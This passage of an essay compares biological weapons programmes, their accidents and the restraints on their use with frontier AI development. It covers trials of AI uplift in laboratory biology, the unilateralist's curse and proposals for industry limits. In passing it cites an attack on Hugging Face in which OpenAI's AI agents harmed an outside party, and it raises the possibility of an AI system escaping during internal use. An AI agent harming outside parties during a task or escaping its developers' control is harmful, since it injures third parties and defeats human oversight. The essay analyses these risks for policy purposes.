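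Accidents began early too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Abram Berlin, deputy director of a Soviet military institute, caught plague during an experiment in 1937. Before he had symptoms, he travelled to Moscow to report on his work, and he infected two other people. All three died. Health officials stopped the outbreak there, and the government moved the institute to an island. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

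The deadliest accident may have come from ordinary medical research. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, so many virologists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A common estimate puts the deaths at about 700,000. No good evidence connects the virus to weapons work. Smaller leaks still happen, and a BMJ article listed by Homeland Security Newswire in November 2026 calls them "not uncommon".

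Nobody has deliberately caused a worldwide disaster with a biological weapon, but the record is short. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection of essays, cites a count of 44 states suspected of seeking such weapons since 1915, of which 23 had or probably had a programme. If each of those programmes had carried an independent 12 per cent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

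Most of these programmes probably could not have caused a worldwide disaster anyway. Carus found that most known programmes after 1945 were small and had only crude ways of spreading disease. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest and most advanced programmes. If only those two could have caused a worldwide disaster, and each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, there would still have been a 25% chance that neither did.

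### The main cases compared

Two of the cases below involve religious groups. The Rajneeshees were followers of an Indian guru who had settled in Oregon, and Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect whose leader preached that the end of the world was near.

| Case | People involved | How secret | Intent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1930s to 1945 | thousands | secret during the war | to kill soldiers and civilians in China | repeated attacks, probably tens of thousands of deaths or more |
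| United States, 1940s to 1969 | about 4,000 at the wartime peak | secret in wartime, partly public later | mainly retaliation | no use in war, and the president ended the programme |
| Soviet Union, about 1928 to 1992 | estimates from 35,000 to over 60,000 at the peak | hidden behind civilian institutes | readiness for a major war | no confirmed use |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | staff of one Soviet military plant | officials blamed bad meat for 13 years | none, since it was an accident | at least 66 deaths |
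| Rajneeshees, 1984 | about a dozen | undetected for a year | to keep voters at home in a local election | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Iraq, 1985 to 1991 | probably a few hundred | hidden from UN inspectors until 1995 | retaliation or last resort | about 160 filled bombs and 25 filled warheads, none used |
| Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | a small group in a sect of thousands | undetected at the time | mass murder | no known deaths from its biological attacks |
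| Anthrax letters, 2001 | one, according to the FBI | the FBI named its suspect after seven years | uncertain | 5 deaths, 17 other people ill |

Large state organisations caused nearly all the deaths from biological weapons and had all the most dangerous capabilities. Small groups were more willing to attack but much less able to. Most of the governments that could attack also had reasons to hold back that small groups did not share. A large team can therefore show restraint for reasons other than its size.

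Small teams also kept their secrets fairly well. Health investigators in Oregon first blamed restaurant workers for the poisonings, and the real cause emerged a year later, when the guru accused some of his followers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher, had sent the anthrax letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from.

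If the FBI is right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone, he is a partial exception to Kelly's claim in The Technium that a lone scientist could not make a lethal infection. But Ivins had spent decades in a government laboratory and used its facilities, and he had far fewer victims than the several hundred in Kelly's claim. The case is better evidence of the danger from a trusted insider than from an amateur working alone.

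### Why Soviet staff did not stop the programme

The Soviet government signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons around the time it started a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production sites that worked under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. Western governments had suspicions, especially after Sverdlovsk, but learned the full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

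Staff refusal explains very little of this record. Some of the earlier scientists were microbiologists whom the secret police arrested in the late 1930s and put to work as prisoners. Zilinskas adds that some of them willingly kept working at the same institutions after their release.

Other scientists wanted the programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, wanted to catch up, and apparently persuaded the country's leaders by stressing what modern biology could do for weapons. People later credited him with saying that the party would never pay for medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas is unsure whether he said it. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed considered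 Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential supporter, though several thought he had no personal interest in weapons.

For many staff, the programme probably meant a well-equipped laboratory and the chance to do modern science, which gave them a reason not to ask many questions. It was also hard to get answers. Even managers in Biopreparat, the civilian part of the programme, lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions and learned some of what they knew from military colleagues. According to Zilinskas, none of the officers and officials who ran the programme has spoken about it publicly, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

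Many of them also seem to have believed they were keeping up with a rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception operation of the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme. The operation may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed this himself until he toured American sites in 1991 and found no weapons work. He defected the following year. His conscience may have mattered, but he left only after losing his main justification for staying.

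The defectors gave Western governments good evidence to confront Moscow with, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so it is hard to say how much the defections contributed to his decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

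### Four explanations for non-use

An actor may refrain from using a biological weapon because it cannot make one work, fears retaliation, has little use for one, or thinks using one would be wrong.

Aum Shinrikyo is the best example of a group limited by inability rather than by conscience or fear of the police. The sect had plenty of money and several university-trained scientists, and it tried repeatedly to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but its biological attacks failed. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The ability attackers need also depends on how much harm they want to do. The Rajneeshees, who were not trying to kill anyone, made hundreds of people ill with little expertise.

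Lack of capability does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane think the best protection against small groups is to limit their access to resources and expertise. Governments have too much of both for this to work, so they recommend policies that make governments not want the weapons.

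Iraq provides the main evidence for deterrence. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and positioned them for use, but it did not use them. The United States had warned Saddam Hussein of severe retaliation if he used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later said they had feared a nuclear response. In the 1980s, Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, neither of which could threaten comparable retaliation. Japan likewise used biological weapons against China, which had none with which to retaliate.

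But Iraqi officials also told UN inspectors that commanders had permission to launch the weapons if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. That never happened, and the American-led forces stopped well short of the capital. Iraq's restraint in a limited war is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders would have done if they had expected to lose everything.

Fear of retaliation can also cause governments to build these weapons. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* describes how Roosevelt and Churchill announced in 1942 that they would use biological weapons only in retaliation. Much of the American work responded to a perceived threat from Germany, although Japan was much more active. The American mistake about Germany in the 1940s helped to justify a programme, as did the Soviet mistake about the Americans in the 1970s.

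Lack of military value best explains why President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons. Leitenberg calls Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969 highly unusual and unanticipated in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The government destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Its advisers thought that germs were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them to deter an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Growing public opposition to chemical and biological weapons probably made the decision easier.

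Biological weapons can also harm the side that uses them. In 1942, Japanese troops reportedly entered an area of China that their own army had contaminated, and more than a thousand of them died. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a pathogen that could cause a pandemic would be useless for both attack and deterrence, because nobody could control where it spread. That gives a government a good reason not to release one, but it would not deter a sect that wanted everyone to die.

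Governments sometimes build weapons that have little military value. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who considered chemical weapons secondary once nuclear weapons existed. The Soviet Union still matched the American arsenal because it could not accept American superiority. A government may therefore acquire weapons it does not expect to use, and still risk leaks or theft.

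Moral refusal has some evidence behind it, but it is the weakest of the four explanations. The 1972 convention says that using germs as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and Michelle Bentley argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection that policymakers pay too little attention to this taboo. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, recalled telling the president in 1944 that germ warfare would violate Christian ethics and the laws of war. The taboo probably makes it harder for leaders to order an attack and defend it afterwards.

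It has done much less to stop people from working on the weapons. The American programme continued for 25 years after Leahy's objection. Doctors and scientists carried out Unit 731's experiments, and EBSCO notes that the United States later gave many of the unit's personnel immunity from prosecution.

Moral refusal is also the only one of the four explanations in which a larger team adds protection, because more people can object. A larger team is more likely to be capable, and its size does little to change an enemy's power to retaliate or the weapon's military value. The historical record therefore gives little support to the argument that large teams are a safeguard.

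### Laboratory skill and the first large trial with AI

AI seems most likely to undermine the explanation based on inability, at least for small groups. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a scientist also needs tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Good written answers may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

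*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus, none of which involved a dangerous virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

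The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

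The trial's results were imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching somebody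 do it.

The result applies only to mid-2025 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. That advice may have caused some of the failures that looked like poor laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

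Researchers also disagree about how long tacit skill takes to acquire. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that beginners can learn basic techniques within weeks, while expert judgement takes years. They think some forms of misuse would need only the basics. Their employer, SecureBio, works on preventing biological misuse, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But many students do learn basic techniques quickly, and Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows only that one group did not become skilled enough.

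The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and did not ask them to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project while avoiding the police. This suggests that even a large improvement in participants' performance might not lead to a similar increase in attacks.

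AI seems to help beginners more with work they can do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes a 2026 study in which novices using AI were about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. If more of the work moves onto computers, or companies offer to carry out the laboratory steps for customers, the need for tacit skill will protect people less.

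If AI helped novices more, the overall danger would not rise in proportion, because few people want to carry out a biological attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is an informed guess, but doubling the risk of a pandemic would still be very serious.

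None of this applies much to a single actor with a large team, who can hire trained biologists. A government that wanted biological weapons did not need AI in the 1970s and does not need it now. AI might still let it develop these weapons with fewer scientists, and so with fewer potential defectors.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Biological weapons and frontier AI differ in ways that mostly make restraint less likely for AI.

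| | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market | none | more than $25 billion a quarter at Anthropic and OpenAI together |
| Purpose | to cause harm | mostly useful work |
| Agreement about the danger | nearly universal | experts and developers disagree |
| Risk to the user | high if the disease spreads | disputed, and easy to underestimate |
| Copying | needs skilled people and a laboratory | needs only a copy of the files |

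Nixon gave up little by ending the American biological weapons programme, because its only customer was a government that did not expect to use the weapons. Their lack of value is the best explanation for his decision, but that explanation hardly applies to an AI product that millions of people pay for.

Refusing on moral grounds is also harder when people dispute the danger. A scientist who fills a bomb with anthrax knows what it is for, but an engineer who improves a model's ability to write software may reasonably think she is doing good, and she may be right. The difference is smaller at the research stage. Tristan Volpe argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection that military biotechnology is closely tied to civilian work and hard to distinguish from it, which makes a ban hard to verify. AI has the same problem, and most AI work has no separate step comparable to filling a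 bomb.

Deterrence works only on people who expect to cause harm and to face the consequences. It might well restrain a government that was thinking of using AI to attack another country. Like liability, it does little to restrain a developer that believes its system is safe.

A developer that lost control of a dangerous AI system would put its own staff and country at risk, much as a contagious disease could reach the side that released it. But generals could see fairly easily that an epidemic might infect their own troops, while a developer has to believe in a danger that many of its competitors deny and that it has a financial reason to doubt.

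Lack of expertise is also a weaker safeguard when a model can be copied. A country that stole a report on the Soviet programme would still have needed scientists who could do the work, whereas a user of open weights needs none of the developer's staff. Adler, who had led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, warned in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that somebody might soon publish a model able to help ordinary people make biological weapons. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had this ability.

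Participants in the trial a few weeks later used Opus 4, among other models, and it did not make them significantly more successful. Anthropic's caution may still have been justified, because the trial could have missed a real effect and the company had said only that it could not rule out the danger. Adler himself accepted that few people want to do such harm, and that materials might be harder to obtain than knowledge.

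The comparison favours AI in some ways. Weapons scientists tried to make their products deadly, while AI developers generally want theirs to be safe, if only because customers want a product that does what they ask. AI companies also publish far more about their work than the Soviet government did, and their staff can leave without fleeing the country. These differences make a deliberate attack by a developer less likely, but they do much less to prevent unintended harm.

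### What carries over

Tacit skill still matters for AI, but in different places. Training a frontier model takes practical experience that developers do not fully write down, which is one reason they pay so much to hire each other's staff. The need for this experience limits who can build a new system, but has little effect on who can use a published one. Even if an AI system gives excellent advice on a physical task, doing the task may still take a person with trained hands.

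The lesson from accidents applies more directly to AI. At Sverdlovsk no leader decided to release anything, so deterrence, military value and conscience could not prevent the release. Alibek later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had restarted the equipment without replacing it. His account is second-hand, but it describes an ordinary failure of communication. OpenAI's teams similarly failed to share what they knew before the Hugging Face attack.

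A large organisation may be more prone to such accidents because it does more work in more places. If each of 50 institutes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak over 20 years is about 63 per cent. Good safety rules can lower the risk at each site, but secrecy makes it harder for sites to learn from each other's mistakes.

The Soviet authorities also made the response to Sverdlovsk worse by hiding the cause. They told doctors and residents that the victims had eaten infected meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. OpenAI was far quicker to tell Hugging Face about its agents, but the people running a classified AI programme might conceal an accident, as the Soviet authorities did.

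AI agents could also cause accidents by taking harmful steps themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that any AI agent had started a biological weapons project or made a dangerous biological agent on its own. In computing, an accident of this kind has already happened, in the attack on Hugging Face.

Deaths from the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk stayed in the dozens partly because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A similar leak of a contagious pathogen could have killed far more people. Leaked AI weights would be more like the contagious pathogen, since people could keep copying them.

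## What changes when several actors could each deploy

When several people hold copies of the same weights, or several developers have built comparable systems, each can decide separately whether to deploy. Avoiding harm then requires all of them to hold back, because a single one who misjudges the danger can cause it.

When any one of several actors can take a harmful step alone, the chance that someone takes it rises with their number, even if they are all careful and well-meaning. The actors disagree about whether the step would do good, and the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The idea comes from auctions, where the winner tends to overpay because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most.

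### Five actors and a harmful system

In the model, deployment has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor estimates V with random error and deploys if the estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1, so deployment would do harm, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then deploys only if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability p of 15.9 per cent.

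If N actors make independent errors and each has a probability p of deploying, the chance that at least one deploys is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula Grimes used for leaks. With p at about 16 per cent, that chance is 57.8 per cent for 5 actors and 82.2 per cent for 10. If all 5 must approve before anyone can deploy, the chance of deployment is p⁵, or about 0.01 per cent.

Adding people therefore reduces the risk if each has a veto, as Kelly assumed, but raises it if each can act alone, as with Torres's buttons. Five companies with cautious boards could together be more dangerous than one company with a slightly careless board.

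Vetoes also block good systems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one actor can block an initiative, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If the true value is +1 instead of −1, five actors with vetoes will block the system 57.8 per cent of the time.

The table shows the same model's results for five ways of deciding. In the column for partly shared errors, half the variance in each actor's error comes from a mistake that all five actors make.

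| How five actors decide | Harmful system goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful system goes ahead, partly shared errors | Good system goes ahead, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can deploy | 57.8% | 41.4% | 99.99% |
| One of them decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 10.6% | 96.9% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 9.8% | 98.7% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 1.5% | 42.2% |

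Shared errors make the curse milder, because five actors who think alike are less likely to include one unusual optimist. But they weaken the vetoes far more, making the harmful system about 150 times more likely to get past them. If all five actors made exactly the same error, the chance of deployment would be 15.9 per cent under every rule.

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges in a note that real actors' information is probably not independent. Frontier developers, for example, train their models in similar ways, use many of the same published tests and hire each other's staff. A flaw in one popular test could lead several of them to think a dangerous model was safe.

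### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who want to act for the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Under this principle, they should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Their paper describes three ways to do this.

The actors can share evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This often helps, but well-informed people can still disagree, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share. An AI developer that explained exactly how its model could help make a weapon might help someone make it.

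The second works even without contact between the actors. Each actor considers what it would imply if only it favoured going ahead, and lowers its estimate of the benefit accordingly, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. In one version of the model, with true values spread evenly around zero, two actors should each deploy only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54, and four actors only if it exceeds 1. If four actors followed that rule in the example above, the chance that one of them deployed the harmful system would fall from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

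This kind of correction would be quite practical for AI developers. A company that learns a rival has shelved a similar model for safety reasons should trust its own favourable test results a little less. However, it would need to know roughly how many others face the same decision, and its count would leave out any secret government programme.

The third way is for each actor to keep their own opinion but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, would remove the bias, though nobody would accept it. Obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote is more realistic. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California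 agreed on guidelines.

Laws help less when the actors are in different countries. If each actor follows its own national law, the country that judges deployment most favourably will probably allow it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step may be skewed, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. This seems a serious problem for AI. Anyone who considered frontier models too dangerous to build has no model to release, so a vote among frontier developers would leave out many of the people most worried about these models.

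### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks existing institutions often deal with it. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets also depend on entrepreneurs who try things that most people consider worthless, even though most people are usually right.

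He makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. His objection therefore hardly applies to a dangerous AI system, since neither the United States nor the EU licenses frontier models.

Hornbein objects more strongly in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He argues that people who defied their societies have done a great deal of good, and cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples. Finding a better way of doing things is already hard, and dissenters already face social pressure and punishment. He thinks a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

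Bostrom and colleagues largely concede the historical objection, writing that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have done more good than harm. They were blunter in the 2013 version, where they called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

They offer two ways to reconcile this with their argument. Strong pressure to conform may have held people back so much that the curse moved them closer to the right level of boldness. Or humanity may have been lucky. If the outcomes of many successful innovations all depended on the same thing, such as whether science happens to be safe, those successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds.

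The record is an especially poor guide to steps that nobody can undo, because a civilisation that had taken a fatal one would not be around to count it. Most of Hornbein's examples are also of a different kind. Hospitals could have dropped the handwashing that Semmelweis recommended if it had not worked. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from regimes that did not share their idea of the common good, so the model does not describe their situation. Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983, helped to prevent an irreversible step, so his case supports giving people vetoes.

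Hornbein accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but he thinks its dangers are well understood and that altruists rarely spread it. People disagree about the dangers of AI, which makes it easier for a well-meaning developer to misjudge them. Altruists have also spread weapons knowledge. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account of how the hydrogen bomb works because its staff believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

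Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is worse when a step is irreversible and milder when others can undo it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest. Publishing a model's weights is similarly hard to reverse, while a monitored service is much easier to withdraw, as the suspension of Fable showed. The principle of conformity is therefore most persuasive for open weights and for any internal use in which a system might escape.

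The principle is less persuasive for whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. An AI company's employee who followed the principle could likewise keep quiet about a danger that her colleagues dismiss. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, who might well want to know. A leak is also irreversible, but a needless warning about a safe model would usually do far less harm than releasing a dangerous one.

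### Competition lowers the threshold

In the model, everyone deploys only if the benefit looks greater than zero. A rival can change that threshold without changing anyone's opinion of the technology. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

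*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how the same pressure works between companies. Suppose being first is worth more than being second, and one company spends less on safety to move faster. Its rivals are now more likely to lose, so they spend less on safety too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems.

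This can go on until winning is barely worthwhile. A company might even release a system it considers worse than nothing, if it expects a rival's system to be worse still.

Suppose each of the five actors will now accept a system with an apparent value as low as −0.5, because losing to a rival seems worse. Each then has a 31 per cent chance of deploying the harmful system, and the chance that at least one does so rises from 58 to 84 per cent. If each will accept an apparent value as low as −1, the chance that at least one deploys it rises to 97 per cent. At that threshold, even a rule that all five must agree would let the system through about 3 per cent of the time, up from 0.01 per cent.

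Having more rivals can itself lower the threshold. In the original example, each of the five actors faces about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will deploy anyway. An actor that counts only the harm it would add, and thinks a second release would make no difference, will therefore count only about half the damage. With nine others, it will count about a fifth.

Anthropic's rules on marginal risk and OpenAI's exception for a rival's release both give a company some room to judge its deployment by how much risk it adds to what others are causing. Each company may be right that it adds little, but together they can still cause all of the harm.

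Competition does not always have this effect. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company can gain by entering a market late and learning from the leader's mistakes, and they say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases. Drug companies also race each other, but regulation and liability set a minimum standard of safety. Evidence from 2026 suggests frontier AI is closer to the pessimistic cases, since Anthropic's growth apparently slowed when its models were less useful than its rivals'.

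According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate on safety under five conditions:

- They trust each other.
- They would gain a lot if everyone cooperated.
- A company that cooperated alone would lose little.
- A company that broke the agreement would gain little.
- They would all lose a lot if nobody cooperated.

Companies that agree on a level of safety can still compete on everything else. An agreement to slow down is harder to separate from ordinary competition, and an antitrust regulator might see it as collusion to hold back a product.

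### Proposals for common limits

As of early December 2026, no group of frontier developers appears to have agreed to limit what its members train or release, although people have been asking for something similar for over a year. In September 2025, more than 200 people called for an international agreement on red lines for AI to be in force by the end of 2026, but their statement did not specify what the red lines should be (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). That November, OpenAI said frontier developers should agree on shared safety principles and on ways to make their race less intense (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*).

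Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. That step has moved furthest partly because a company loses little by admitting evaluators when its rivals do not, but could lose its lead by slowing down alone.

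Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading developers could have slowed down at any time. The obstacles they listed were competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump.

OpenAI had sent mixed signals a few days earlier. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. Also on 6 September, the company announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves.

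Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

He suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

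Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He did not propose that range as the limit.

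Unlike a rule about releases, a limit on perplexity could restrain developers before they use a model internally, because they can measure perplexity during training. But Exame points out that developers use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that they can make a model more capable after its main training without changing the perplexity measured during that training. Pachocki therefore wants several measures combined and common standards for testing and disclosure.

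Altman supported the limits. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he also wants developers to have shared ways to evaluate each model and challenge its safety case by the time anyone first uses it. He linked this to the voluntary White House Accord, which is the closest thing to a common commitment so far but sets no shared limit on capability. Exame reported that Pachocki's essay did not announce an agreement between companies.

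The calls continued in December. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) relays an Axios report that leaders of all four companies had asked for limits on the same day. Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. He also proposed compulsory audits and letting the government block training or releases.

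If every leading developer observed such a pause, none would fall behind the others. If a company with a four-month lead over a rival paused alone for 90 days, it would lose about three-quarters of that lead, and a second pause would put it behind. This is a good reason for the government to impose the rule.

David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But a pause between models would most hurt the companies that already use AI heavily to build the next ones, and those are probably the leading companies.

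### What the United States and China have agreed

A rule that bound every American developer would not bind Chinese ones, and fear of China is one reason the American government resists such rules. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

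Before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of US-China talks on AI. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. It is unclear whether the two sides have held a formal session yet.

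An alert would help after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, especially if the victim was in the other country, but it would not let either government veto the other's systems. Sharing test methods could do more to prevent a mistake, because a developer might learn of a danger that its own tests had missed. But if both countries relied on the same methods, any error in those methods would affect both.

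BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The clearest commitment an official has described is military. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

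VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Both governments also continued to compete. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, BigGo Finance reported. Such restrictions may reduce the number of actors able to build a dangerous system, but they probably also reduce the trust needed for an agreement. During the same visit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

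The understanding on military decisions would not stop a company in either country from training or releasing a dangerous civilian system, even if both leaders keep to it. Neither government appears to have said how the other could check that its armed forces were complying.

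## Whether the constraints are independent

Every constraint on a developer has gaps, but a dangerous release would have to get past the staff, the suppliers, the board, the law and public opinion. This is less reassuring the more often those constraints fail together.

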